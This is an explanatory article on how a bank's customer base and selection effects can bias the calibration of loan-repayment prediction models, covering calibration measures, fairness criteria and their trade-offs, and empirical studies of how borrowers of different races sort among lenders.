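# How a bank's customer base can bias the calibration of repayment-prediction models

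## What does a repayment model predict, and when is it calibrated?

A repayment model is a statistical model that estimates a person's probability of repaying a loan. Lenders use this estimate, called the score, to decide whom to lend to and how much interest to charge. They build the model from records of past loans, but a bank has records only for its own borrowers. Those borrowers may differ from other people in their finances and in protected class, a trait such as race or sex that lenders may not legally use to discriminate. So a model can fit a bank's customers well and still give wrong probabilities for other people, and the errors can be larger for one group than for another. Whether this happens depends on how people became customers.

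The model's inputs, X, are facts the lender has about a person at the time of the application, such as debts, missed payments, the length of the credit history and perhaps income. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) built a model to compare with a widely used commercial score, and gave it 79 such items from the files of the credit bureau Experian. The outcome, Y, is 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default. The score is f, and the protected class is A. American lenders leave A out of X to comply with fair-lending law, which makes their models group-blind. Credit researchers usually code default as 1 instead and estimate the probability of default, which is one minus f.

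### What counts as repaid

A lender cannot wait for every loan to run its course before building a model, so modellers choose a time window and a threshold of lateness, and count a loan as repaid if it did not cross the threshold within the window. According to Albanesi and Vamossy, commercial credit scores predict whether a person will fall 90 days or more behind on any debt in the next eight quarters. FICO, the company behind the best-known American score, uses two snapshots of each person's credit file, taken 24 months apart. According to its *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2*, FICO takes the predictors from the earlier snapshot and uses the later one to classify people as good or bad payers.

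Other lenders use thresholds from 30 to 180 days and windows from 6 to 24 months, depending on the product, type of customer and bank, according to *Simulation-based optimisation of the timing of loan recovery across different portfolios* (Botha, Beyers and de Villiers, 2020). Guidance on the international capital rules from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) treats 90 days as standard but allows banks using their own risk models to wait 180 days for retail loans.

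A repayment probability of 0.90 has a definite meaning only once the product, time window and default threshold are fixed. Someone who falls 100 days behind and then catches up counts as a defaulter under a 90-day threshold but not under a 180-day one. A loan that fails in month 20 counts as repaid if the window is a year. A score that predicts trouble on any debt measures something different from a bank's model of its own car loans. A model that is calibrated under one definition will therefore usually be miscalibrated under another.

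### From a score to a decision or a price

The simplest way to use a score is to set a cut-off. The bank approves an application if the predicted probability of default is no higher than a limit based on how much risk the bank will accept. An error in the score then matters only if it changes whether the application is approved.

Pricing is more sensitive to calibration errors because it uses the predicted probability itself. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audits an American online lender that sets a higher target return for a loan when it expects to lose a larger share of the principal. The expected loss for each month is the probability of default in that month multiplied by the amount the lender would lose, which is the outstanding principal minus what it expects to recover. The share is the sum of these monthly losses divided by the original principal.

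A wrong score leads a lender to charge the wrong interest rate. Suppose a lender wants only to break even on a one-year loan and recovers nothing after a default. It needs an interest rate r such that f × (1 + r) = 1, where f is the score, so a score of 0.90 gives a rate of 11.1%. If 94% of borrowers with that score repay, the lender makes 4.4% on them, and they pay 11.1% when the break-even rate is 6.4%. If only 84% repay, the lender loses 6.7%, and the break-even rate is 19%.

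### Calibration, calibration within groups and sufficiency

A score is calibrated if, among people with a score of p, a share p repay, for every value of p that occurs:

P(Y=1 | f=p) = p

Calibration within groups requires this of each protected group separately:

P(Y=1 | f=p, A=a) = p, for every group a

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, gave the condition that name. Sufficiency is the requirement that people with the same score repay at the same rate whatever their group, whether or not that rate equals the score:

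P(Y=1 | f=p, A=a) = P(Y=1 | f=p), for every group a

Suppose 1,000 borrowers all have a score of 0.90, with 600 in group A=0 and 400 in group A=1. The table shows two ways their loans might turn out.

| | Borrowers with score 0.90 | Repaid, if the groups differ | Repaid, if the groups are alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A=0 | 600 | 564 (94%) | 510 (85%) |
| Group A=1 | 400 | 336 (84%) | 340 (85%) |
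| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 850 (85%) |

Where the groups differ, exactly 900 of the 1,000 repay, so the score is calibrated. But it is four points too low for A=0 and six points too high for A=1. An analyst who looked only at the bottom row would miss these errors. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, give a more extreme example from criminal justice. Of 100 released prisoners with a score of 0.8 for reoffending, 80 reoffend, as predicted. However, all 80 are among the 81 men, and none of the 19 women reoffend.

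When borrowers who score 0.90 repay at the same rate of 85% in both groups, the score is too high for everybody and calibration fails. Sufficiency still holds, because a lender who knows the score learns nothing more about repayment from the group. The lender can fix the calibration by reading 0.90 as 0.85, which makes the score calibrated within both groups. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) states the general result that calibration within groups implies sufficiency, and that sufficiency implies calibration within groups once the scores are relabelled. When the groups repay at different rates, relabelling doesn't help, because any single number that replaces 0.90 will be wrong for at least one group. The lender would need a way to tell the groups apart, either A itself or another predictor.

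Papers use these names inconsistently. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) warn in a footnote to *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that earlier papers had used "calibration" for both conditions, but their own abstract describes group calibration in terms that fit sufficiency. Loi and Heitz call sufficiency "between-group calibration". Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, define "calibration" as independence of Y and A given the prediction, which is also sufficiency. A result about one condition need not hold for the other, so it helps to check which formula a paper uses.

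None of the three guarantees that a model is useful. If a bank gave every applicant the same score, equal to the overall repayment rate, its model would be calibrated but would not separate good risks from bad ones. Liu and colleagues note that giving each person their group's average repayment rate as a score satisfies even calibration within groups.

### Measuring calibration

Scores rarely repeat exactly, so analysts sort them into bins, say 0.85 to 0.90 and 0.90 to 0.95, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of borrowers in it who repaid. Plotting the share who repaid against the average score gives a reliability curve. For a calibrated model, the points lie along the diagonal, and a point below it means that borrowers in that bin repaid less often than predicted.

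Expected calibration error boils the curve down to one number. It is the average distance between score and outcome, with each bin b weighted by its share of the people:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share repaid in b − average score in b|

For the table above, which has a single bin, ECE is 0.05 where the groups are alike and zero where they differ, even though the score is then wrong by a different amount for each group. Liu and colleagues define two gaps that help show this. The calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the repayment rate of people in the same group with that score. The sufficiency gap is the average distance between that group's rate and the rate of everyone with that score. Where the groups differ, both gaps are 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.048. Where they are alike, the calibration gap is 0.05 and the sufficiency gap is zero.

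Splitting by group makes the samples smaller. If a group's true repayment rate is 90%, the observed rate among 400 people has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so an observed 84% would be hard to explain by chance. Among 40 people, the standard error is nearly 5 points, and chance could plausibly explain an observed 84%.

Binning can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose half the people in a bin have a score of 0.87 and repay at 92%, while the other half have a score of 0.93 and repay at 88%. The average score and the average repayment rate are both 0.90, so the bin adds nothing to the measured error, although every score in it is off by five points. Narrower bins help but hold fewer people. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) show in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that when a model's scores fill an interval, no estimator of the squared form of ECE, binned or not, is accurate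 for every possible population, however large the sample. Their substitute sorts people by score, multiplies each person's error (Y − f) by the next person's, and averages the products. This average is zero in expectation if the model is calibrated, and tends to be positive when neighbouring scores are both too high or both too low. Its expected value never exceeds the true squared error, and comes close to it when the error changes smoothly with the score. For most audits of a loan book, a reliability curve for each group, with error bars, is probably still the place to start.

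### Why good ranking is not enough

Lenders often judge a model by how well it ranks people by their likelihood of repaying. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who repaid has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who defaulted. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, squaring every score leaves it unchanged. But squaring would make accurate repayment probabilities too low, turning 0.90 into 0.81 and 0.50 into 0.25.

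Commercial credit scores are an extreme case, since a number between 300 and 850 is not a probability until someone attaches a repayment rate to it. Using American credit files from 2004 to 2015, Albanesi and Vamossy found that the score they studied had an AUC of about 85%, but also found large gaps between the default rates it implied and the actual rates, mostly among people with low scores. The high AUC did not rule out these gaps, though their apparent size depends partly on how ranks are converted to probabilities.

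In the audit by Coots and colleagues, the lender withheld its own score, so the researchers trained two models on its data, one group-blind and one with estimates of each borrower's race and gender. Their AUCs were 0.665 and 0.667, too close to be a reason for choosing either model. Yet the group-blind model underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and somewhat overestimated that of women, while the other model made neither error.

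### Customer base and target population

Each repayment rate so far has been a share of a particular set of people. Let S=1 mark the people in a bank's data. They are its customer base: they applied for a loan, the bank approved them and they took it. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the lender never sees how the applicants it refused would have repaid. It knows even less about people who never applied. The target population is whoever the model will be used on, such as next year's applicants or the applicants of another bank that buys the model. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes the two populations with two distributions. The bank learns from its customers' distribution, P(X, Y, A | S=1), but wants accurate predictions for the target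 population's, P(X, Y, A).

Calibration therefore depends on both the score and the population, as Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out about advertising scores in *Lost in the Funnel*. If the two groups in the table keep their repayment rates of 94% and 84%, but the target population has 400 people from A=0 and 600 from A=1 at that score, the overall rate drops to 88%. The score is then calibrated for the customers but not for the target population, even though no individual has become less likely to repay.

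### Causal graphs and the effect of looking only at customers

Besides changing the mix of groups, selection can make two unrelated traits correlated among the people selected. Causal graphs are the standard tool for identifying when this happens.

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect, with no loops. A path is any route between two variables along the arrows, whichever way they point. A path is open if it can carry a statistical association and blocked if it cannot. Conditioning on a variable, which means looking only at people who share a value of it, can open or block a path.

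If a poor record (X) leads to a high interest rate (M), which leads to missed payments (Y), the path X → M → Y is open. Conditioning on M blocks it, so among borrowers who pay the same rate, the record gives no further information about missed payments through that path. Conditioning on a common cause also blocks a path. If losing a job (U) both spoils the record and leads to default, X ← U → Y is open until one conditions on U. Conditioning on a common effect has the opposite result, so the path A → S ← X is blocked until one conditions on S.

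Anthis and Veitch illustrate this last pattern with a bank that people choose partly because of their protected class and partly because of their financial records. Suppose that half of 1,000 people belong to group A=1 and that half of each group have strong records, so there are 250 people in each of the four combinations. The bank attracts everyone in A=1 and everyone with a strong record, perhaps because it has branches in the neighbourhoods where A=1 lives and advertises good rates to careful savers elsewhere. Its customers are then all 500 members of A=1, half of whom have strong records, and the 250 members of A=0 with strong records. Group and record were unrelated among the 1,000 people but are related among the 750 customers, because the bank attracts members of A=0 only if they have strong records.

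This can also happen when attraction is less absolute. If group and record each only raise the chance of becoming a customer, they will generally be related among customers too. The exception is when belonging to A=1 multiplies that chance by the same factor for people with strong and weak records. Group and record then stay unrelated in the bank's data. Outside textbook examples, the two are seldom unrelated to start with, and selection strengthens, weakens or reverses the existing link.

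The false link can extend to repayment. Suppose people with strong records repay at 95% and people with weak ones at 85%, whatever their group. In the whole population, both groups repay at 90%. Among customers, A=0 repays at 95% and A=1 at 90%, so a model given only a person's group would learn a five-point difference that does not exist among the 1,000. This happens because conditioning on S opens the path A → S ← X → Y. Conditioning on X as well blocks that path, so a model that uses the record correctly predicts 95% and 85% for both groups. If the bank had instead drawn people by a trait that is related to repayment but not observed by the model, conditioning on X would leave the path through that trait open.

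## Why is calibration used as a test of fairness, and what does it leave out?

Calibration first became a fairness criterion in educational testing. In the 1960s, according to Liu and colleagues, researchers compared how well test scores predicted later results in different groups of students. The idea drew wider attention in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Critics answered that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both findings were correct, but they rest on different ideas of fairness, and the same disagreement arises in lending.

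### The same score should mean the same risk

Calibration is used as a test of fairness because a lender needs a score to mean the same chance of repayment in every group. If 0.90 means a 94% chance in one group and 84% in the other, a lender that requires 92% will refuse everyone with that score, including people in the safer group, who meet the requirement. If it sets prices by the score instead, the safer group pays too much. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a lender who notices the difference has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group, a reason that calibration within groups removes.

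*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows miscalibration by sex in COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida. Fewer than half of the women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A woman with a seven was about as risky as a man with a five, so a judge who treated equal scores alike would be too harsh on women. The remedy was to take sex into account, as Wisconsin does. American lenders, whose models are group-blind, have less freedom to fix the same problem.

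### Why a well-fitted model tends towards sufficiency

A lender may get close to calibration within groups without aiming for it. Model-fitting software minimises prediction error, and when groups with the same score repay at different rates, giving them different scores reduces that error. In the earlier example, replacing 0.90 with 0.94 for the 600 people in one group and 0.84 for the 400 in the other lowers the average squared error by 0.6 × 0.04² + 0.4 × 0.06² = 0.0024. If the data contain any clue to group membership, minimising error therefore tends to make the model use it.

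Liu and colleagues turned this into a bound. Call the excess loss the difference in average squared error between a model and the best possible score, which knows both X and A. Then:

larger of the calibration gap and the sufficiency gap ≤ 4 × √(excess loss)

If 0.94 and 0.84 are the best possible scores in the example, the excess loss is 0.0024 and the bound is 0.196. The actual gaps are both 0.048, so the bound is loose here. But the bound approaches zero as the excess loss does, which forces the gaps towards zero too.

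Excess loss can come from too few training cases, which more data fixes, or from a model too rigid to fit the pattern, which a more flexible model fixes. A group-blind model can also have excess loss because it lacks information, when people with the same X repay at different rates in different groups and X doesn't reveal the group. Neither more data nor a more flexible model fixes that problem.

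Liu and colleagues used census records on 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Leaving out race and sex made calibration only slightly worse, presumably because the other predictors contained much of the same information. The sufficiency gap shrank as the training set grew. They concluded that calibration within groups is an adequate standard of fairness only for someone who already expects ordinary machine learning to be fair when it has enough data. A lender that passes the test may have done nothing for fairness beyond fitting its model well.

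### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Two rival criteria concern how a lender's decisions fall on each group. Let D=1 mean that the lender approves an application. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group:

P(D=1 | A=a) = P(D=1), for every group a

Equalized odds compares people with the same repayment outcome. Those who would repay must have the same chance of approval whatever their group, and so must those who would default:

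P(D=1 | Y=y, A=a) = P(D=1 | Y=y), for every group a and for y = 0 and 1

Both criteria can also be applied to scores, by comparing score distributions instead of approval rates. All of these criteria are statistical, whereas counterfactual fairness is causal and requires that a person's score would have been the same if their protected class had been different.

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for a loan, and the lender gives each person a score of 0.95 or 0.45. The scores are calibrated within both groups, and the lender approves everyone who scores 0.95.

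| | Group A=0 | Group A=1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.95, approved | 900 (855 repay) | 700 (665 repay) |
| Score 0.45, refused | 100 (45 would repay) | 300 (135 would repay) |
| Repayment rate of the whole group | 90% | 80% |
| Approval rate, everyone | 90% | 70% |
| Approval rate, people who would repay | 95% | 83% |
| Approval rate, people who would default | 45% | 17.5% |

The lender violates both criteria. Members of A=1 who would repay face a 17% chance of refusal, compared with 5% for their counterparts in A=0.

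### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

No cleverer calibrated score could remove all of these differences. Kleinberg and colleagues proved this for average scores with two equations. Calibration within groups makes each group's average score equal its repayment rate. Let y be the average score of people who repay and x the average score of people who default, and require both to be the same in the two groups. Then:

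0.90y + 0.10x = 0.90

0.80y + 0.20x = 0.80

The first equation gives x = 9(1 − y) and the second gives x = 4(1 − y). Both hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means the lender predicts every outcome perfectly. If the two groups repaid at the same rate, the two equations would be identical and have other solutions. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately meeting all the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal repayment rates.

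Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Let p be a group's repayment rate and v the share of its approved applicants who repay. Translated into lending terms, the formula is:

approval rate of defaulters = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × approval rate of repayers

In the table, v is 95% in both groups, but p/(1 − p) is 9 for A=0 and 4 for A=1. If the lender approved 95% of the repayers in each group and kept v at 95%, it would approve 45% of the defaulters in A=0 and 20% of those in A=1.

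How large must the violations be? Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, answered this for any score that is calibrated overall:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × [P(A=1 | Y=1) − P(A=1 | Y=0)]

Imbalance is the difference in average score between the groups among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference in repayment between the groups among people with the same score. Each is a weighted sum that gives the most weight to outcomes or scores shared by many people from both groups. In the table, the mean squared error is 0.0875, and A=1 makes up 47% of repayers and 67% of defaulters, so the total is −0.017. All of it is imbalance, because the scores are calibrated within groups. Repayers have an average score of 0.87 in A=1 and 0.93 in A=0.

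A more accurate model shrinks this total, while a change that does not affect accuracy can only shift unfairness from one form to another. The total is a net figure, however, so it can be small even when there are large violations in opposite directions.

Defenders of calibration reply that unequal error rates are poor evidence of unfair treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that applying the same cut-off to everyone will usually produce unequal error rates when risk is distributed differently in the two groups. To approve 95% of the repayers in A=1, the lender in the table would have to accept about 211 of the 300 people with a score of 0.45. About 116 of those 211 would default and face fees, penalties and a damaged credit record.

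Requiring equal error rates can also favor less accurate predictions. Using the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel made the scores of Black defendants less informative by averaging those of low-risk and high-risk people. The share of non-reoffenders who would be detained under a fixed cut-off became equal for Black and white defendants only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance.

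This reply works best when the scores are accurate and a wrong decision harms everyone about equally. It offers little to the repayers in A=1, whom the lender still refuses more often. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination can cause differences in risk, but argue that this does not make an accurate estimate of present risk unfair. They also allow that a bank might justifiably set different standards for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth. In a rewrite of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue for judging algorithms by their consequences in each setting instead of by any formal criterion.

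The impossibility results still allow calibration to be combined with some equality in approval rates. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a simulated lender that approves only applicants with scores above about 0.9. The paper's method produces calibrated scores that give repayers with more and less education the same chance of approval, though defaulters' approval rates may differ between the two groups. Compared with ordinary prediction from all the data, the method approved more of the less educated repayers and fewer of the highly educated ones, and it cost the lender more.

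The table shows how such a compromise is possible. Suppose the lender approves scores of 0.90 or more. It could merge about 78 people from the lower-scoring part of A=1 with the 700 above them and give them all a score of 0.90, their average repayment rate. It could also move about 71 people in A=0 from the higher-scoring part to the lower one, and give everyone there the new average of 0.66. The scores would still be calibrated within groups, and 87.5% of repayers in each group would get loans. But the lender would refuse some people with a 95% repayment rate and approve others with a 45% rate.

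### Calibrated scores that discard information

A lender can also merge people in this way to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to avoid Black applicants and scores everyone by zip code alone. The scores are calibrated within both groups if Black and white residents of the same zip code default at similar rates. But if Black applicants mostly live in zip codes with more defaults, the bank can still refuse nearly all of them.

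For example, suppose that people with strong records repay at 95% and people with weak ones at 65%. In the east of a city, half the applicants have strong records, so 80% repay. In the west, nine in ten do, so 92% repay. The mix of records within each district is the same for both groups, so if a bank scores applicants by district, its scores pass a calibration check by group. If the bank requires a score of 0.90, it approves everyone in the west, including people with weak records, and refuses everyone in the east. If 800 of 1,000 applicants from A=1 live in the east, the bank turns away 400 people in that group with strong records, 95% of whom would have repaid.

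This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. A decision-maker can also discriminate by ignoring information about the favoured group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) gives the example of a court that labels all white defendants average-risk, so that the most dangerous of them avoid detention. The label is calibrated, because Black and white defendants who receive it both reoffend 20% of the time.

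Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend basing scores on all the available evidence and applying one cut-off to everybody. Such scores will usually be calibrated, but they regard that as a by-product. The bank's scheme also reduces its profit, and a rival model that used people's records would predict repayment better. An auditor could look for such a model, or check calibration among people with strong records as well as by group. In the east, those people have a score of 0.80 and repay at 95%. Both checks require the records that the bank chose to ignore.

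### What a cut-off does to a calibrated score

Even when a score uses all the evidence and satisfies sufficiency, a lender's decisions based on it can fail to. Suppose the bank now uses people's records to give each applicant a score of 0.95 or 0.65, and approves applicants with either score. If nine in ten approved applicants in A=0 have the higher score, 92% of the group's approved applicants repay. If only half of those in A=1 have it, 80% repay. The approved applicants' repayment rates differ because the mix of scores differs between the groups, even though applicants with the same score repay at the same rate in both.

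The 2016 draft of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* mistakenly treated it as easy to verify that if groups have equal outcome rates at every score, they also have equal rates among everyone above a cut-off. Chouldechova's 2017 version states that the rates above the cut-off can still differ.

Benger and Ligett measured the effect in published statistics on American TransRisk credit scores. The data give the default rate at each score, separately by race, from which Benger and Ligett derived calibrated repayment probabilities for each group. The most accurate rule approves anyone whose probability is at least one half. They then looked for the most accurate rule under which the repayment rate among approved borrowers is the same in both groups, as is the rate at which refused applicants would have repaid.

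| | Most accurate rule | Most accurate rule with equal repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment among the approved, white | 0.9101 | 0.9116 |
| Repayment among the approved, Black | 0.7854 | 0.9116 |
| Repayment among the refused, white | 0.1980 | 0.2346 |
| Repayment among the refused, Black | 0.1289 | 0.2346 |
| Share of correct decisions | 0.8819 | 0.8676 |

Restoring parity lowers accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, or about 14 more wrong decisions per 1,000. It also requires a different rule for each race. Black applicants face a higher cut-off than before. For white applicants, no cut-off produces the required pair of rates, because cut-offs separate good risks from bad ones too well. One solution is to apply a cut-off to some white applicants and decide the rest by lottery, so that the lender refuses some safe borrowers and approves some risky ones at random. The rates in the table imply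 that both groups receive fewer loans than under the most accurate rule. A lender that must ignore race could not use the new rule.

Corbett-Davies and Goel's defence of a single standard applies here too. The most accurate rule used a cut-off of one half for everyone, so lower repayment among approved Black borrowers does not mean that the lender held them to a lower standard. The gap reflects how many people in each group were well above the cut-off. A cut-off of one half is also unrealistically low for most lending, since a lender that recovers nothing from defaulters would need to charge 100% interest to break even on a borrower at that cut-off. With calibrated scores and a cut-off of 0.90, repayment among approved borrowers would be between 90% and 100% in both groups, so the gap could not exceed ten points.

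A cut-off can turn a small difference in risk into a large difference in decisions. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) imagine a company that has hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. An algorithm that knows only an applicant's sex and applies a 50% cut-off will reject every woman and hire every man. Its scores are calibrated, but the cut-off turns a two-point difference in scores into a 100-point difference in hiring rates. A lender that uses scores to set interest rates instead avoids this jump, but depends more on each probability being accurate.

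### A check covers only the people in the data

All these examples assume someone knows who would have repaid. A real lender knows this only for its own borrowers, so it cannot fill in the "refused" rows of either table. An ordinary calibration check also leaves out refused applicants, because it compares scores with repayments the lender has seen.

Suppose a bank has 400 customers from A=1 with a score of 0.90, and 360 of them repay, so the score passes the calibration check exactly. Another 600 people from A=1 have the same predictor values but have never borrowed from the bank, and only 480 of them would repay a loan. The repayment rate among all 1,000 is 84%, so the score is six percentage points too high for the population the bank wants to lend to.

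Liu and colleagues' bound does not help here, because fitting the model to customers minimises error only among customers. With a larger sample of customers, the lender would only estimate the 90% more precisely. Pfohl and colleagues stress that a lender cannot detect such errors from the observed data without knowing how people came to be in it.

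## How do people come to borrow from one bank rather than another?

Before a loan can appear in a bank's data, the borrower has to hear of it, apply, win approval and accept the offer. Let U stand for traits that bear on repayment but that the model does not observe, such as knowing that one's employer is about to cut jobs. A person's chance of ending up in the data is then a product of four chances:

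P(S=1 | A, X, U) = P(hears) × P(applies, having heard) × P(approved, having applied) × P(accepts, once approved)

Each of the four steps can depend on protected class (A), traits that predict repayment (X) and unseen traits (U). Selection on predictors means that entry into the data depends on A and X, but not on repayment itself once these are known. Selection on unseen traits means that entry also depends on something in U, which happens if even one step depends on it. Only selection on unseen traits can change how often people of a given class and record repay in the data.

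| Step | Who decides | What the decision depends on | Selection the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing of the loan | Bank or advertising platform | Credit file, address, expected response | On predictors |
| Applying | Borrower | Price, existing bank, expected chance of approval | On predictors, perhaps also on unseen traits |
| Approval | Bank | Score, documents, staff judgement | Mostly on predictors |
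| Accepting the offer | Borrower | Terms, rival offers, private plans | On predictors, and in some markets on unseen traits |

The order can vary. American card issuers often approve people before writing to them, so a reply is both an application and an acceptance.

### Borrowers' choices and banks' refusals

Most research on missing repayment data concerns applicants whom the bank refused. Its main tool is reject inference, a family of methods that estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. These methods can use the applicant's form and the bank's reason for refusing, which is usually based on the same predictors that the model uses. But the bank has no form from someone who never applied, and that person may have stayed away for any reason.

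Far more people can choose not to apply for a loan than are refused one. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, describe a South African lender that mailed loan offers to 57,533 former clients. Only 5,028 applied. The lender approved 4,348 of them, and all of those took the loan. Of the people who were mailed an offer, 91% did not apply and about 1% applied but were refused. The lender had written only to people with good repayment histories, so it had little reason to refuse them. But even if it had refused half the applicants, as it normally did with new ones, they would have been only 4% of the people on the mailing list.

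Many of those who ignored the letter presumably didn't need a loan that month. Their absence from the customer base can bias calibration, because people often need cash when something has gone wrong, which can also make it harder for them to repay.

### Who hears of the loan

A bank that advertises by mail chooses who receives its offers. According to a teaching case by Al-Najjar, Besanko and Uchoa, a major American card issuer sent hundreds of thousands of offers at a time, choosing recipients by their credit scores, past missed payments and other information from credit bureaus. If the repayment model uses the same information, choosing recipients this way is selection on predictors.

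When a lender advertises online, it sets a budget and an audience, and the advertising platform chooses which members of that audience see the advertisement. The platform favours people who seem most likely to respond, unless other advertisers will pay more to reach them. Men and women, or Black and white people, can therefore see a loan advertisement at different rates even if the lender never asked for that. An auditor can look for such differences by buying the same advertisement for audiences whose make-up is known and counting who sees it. The auditor cannot tell from this count who later borrowed or repaid. Platforms also use browsing history, which a repayment model normally lacks. If someone who has been searching for debt advice sees more loan advertisements than a neighbour with the same credit file, traits missing from the model's data have affected who hears of the loan.

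People who approach a lender themselves may not get equal treatment, although fair-lending law limits how far lenders can discourage them. Bayer, Ferreira and Ross (2017), in *What Drives Racial and Ethnic Differences in High Cost Mortgages?*, cite two field studies in which lenders gave more information and help to white people who enquired about mortgages. In one, lenders were also more likely to follow up after a white person first contacted them.

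### Which groups use which lenders

In their own study, Bayer and colleagues examined the mortgages that people ended up with. They linked government records of mortgages made between 2004 and 2007 in seven American metropolitan areas to property records and Experian credit reports. They called a loan high-cost if its annual percentage rate was at least three percentage points above the interest rate on Treasury securities of similar maturity. About 8.7% of white home buyers had such a loan. The table shows how many percentage points more likely Black and Hispanic buyers were to have one, as the comparison with white buyers becomes stricter.

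| White buyers used for comparison | Black buyers | Hispanic buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Similar income and neighbourhood | +20.3 | +14.0 |
| Also similar credit score, debts and down payment | +8.7 | +6.9 |
| Also the same lender | +3.6 | +2.4 |

In the final version of their study, Bayer, Ferreira and Ross (2018) found that 55% to 65% of the gap between Black and Hispanic buyers and financially similar white buyers disappears when the buyers also share a lender. Most of the gap therefore came from Black and Hispanic buyers using different lenders from white buyers. The comparison already accounts for credit records, so protected class itself, or something close to it, helped determine where people borrowed.

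These lenders' borrowers were unusually likely to face foreclosure. Bayer and colleagues estimated how much more likely each lender's borrowers were to receive a foreclosure notice by March 2009 than expected from their finances and loans. This measure explained 74% of the part of the Black–white gap that came from using different lenders, and 91% of that part of the Hispanic–white gap. The results were similar when they measured each lender's risk using only its white borrowers, so the lenders seem to have made risky loans to everyone. Borrowers with poor credit scores and small down payments were also more likely to use these lenders.

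People at high-risk lenders lost their homes more often than a model using credit scores, debts and down payments would have predicted. This may be because they differed from other borrowers in ways the data do not record. Bayer and colleagues add that people who sort themselves among lenders by credit score presumably also sort themselves by such unrecorded traits. But harsh loan terms can also cause defaults. When Bayer and colleagues allowed for whether each loan was high-cost, their measure of lender risk still captured most of the differences it had explained before. They could not see other terms, such as low introductory rates combined with penalties for early repayment, and they accept that such terms might be behind the result.

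The mortgage data also contain only completed loans, so they can't show whether a buyer went to a high-risk lender first or only after a cheaper one refused. Bayer and colleagues cite evidence that Black and Hispanic borrowers are less likely to compare prices across lenders. They also mention settlements with large banks that the Justice Department had accused of steering Black and Hispanic customers to their more expensive subsidiaries.

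Small-business lending shows an even sharper division. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) studied the Paycheck Protection Program, the American government's support for small firms during the COVID-19 pandemic. Private lenders made the loans, but the government guaranteed them in full and fixed their size as a share of payroll. The researchers inferred the owner's race for 4.2 million loans from names and locations. Fintech lenders, which operate online and automate most of their processing, made 17.4% of all the loans but 53.6% of those to Black-owned firms. Black-owned firms received 26.5% of the fintechs' loans, 6.2% of the four largest banks' loans and 3.3% of small banks' loans.

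Black-owned firms were 40 percentage points more likely than other firms to have borrowed from a fintech, but only 12.1 points more likely than other firms with the same loan size, zip code, industry and legal form. Black-owned firms were more often small and in places with few bank branches, and fintechs could reach those places and make small loans cheaply. For a model that included these traits, the part of the gap they explain would be selection on predictors.

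Banks served their existing customers first, which might explain the remaining 12.1 points. About two-thirds of the loans from the four largest banks went to firms that already had a checking account there. But in a sample of about 168,000 firms whose bank statements Howell and colleagues could read, Black-owned firms were 5.5 points more likely to use a fintech, and the gap was the same among firms with accounts at the same bank. Fintech users were overrepresented in this sample, so the result may not apply as well to other firms.

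### People who expect a refusal

Some people do not apply for a loan because they think the bank will turn them down. Suppose an application costs a business owner $60 in time and trouble, and the loan would be worth $200 to the business. Applying makes sense if the chance of approval is above 30%. Of two owners with identical records, one who expects a 40% chance will apply and one who expects 20% will not. The bank's reputation therefore affects which owners it can learn about, even before it has refused anyone.

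When business owners do not apply for a loan because they expect a bad outcome, the reason for that expectation determines the kind of selection. If owners from one group expect worse treatment because of how banks have treated people like them, whether they apply depends on protected class. If an owner is pessimistic because a large customer is about to leave, whether they apply depends on a trait that is relevant to repayment but missing from the model's data. In both cases, the bank observes only that the owner did not apply.

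Howell and colleagues cite Federal Reserve surveys showing that Black-owned firms are more likely than others to apply to fintechs. They suggest this may be because owners expect less discrimination there. In places where measured implicit bias against Black people was one standard deviation higher, Black-owned firms were a further 1.3 percentage points more likely to have a fintech loan. Howell and colleagues read this as a sign of discrimination by banks. The pattern could also arise if owners expected discrimination and avoided banks, and discrimination and avoidance probably reinforce each other.

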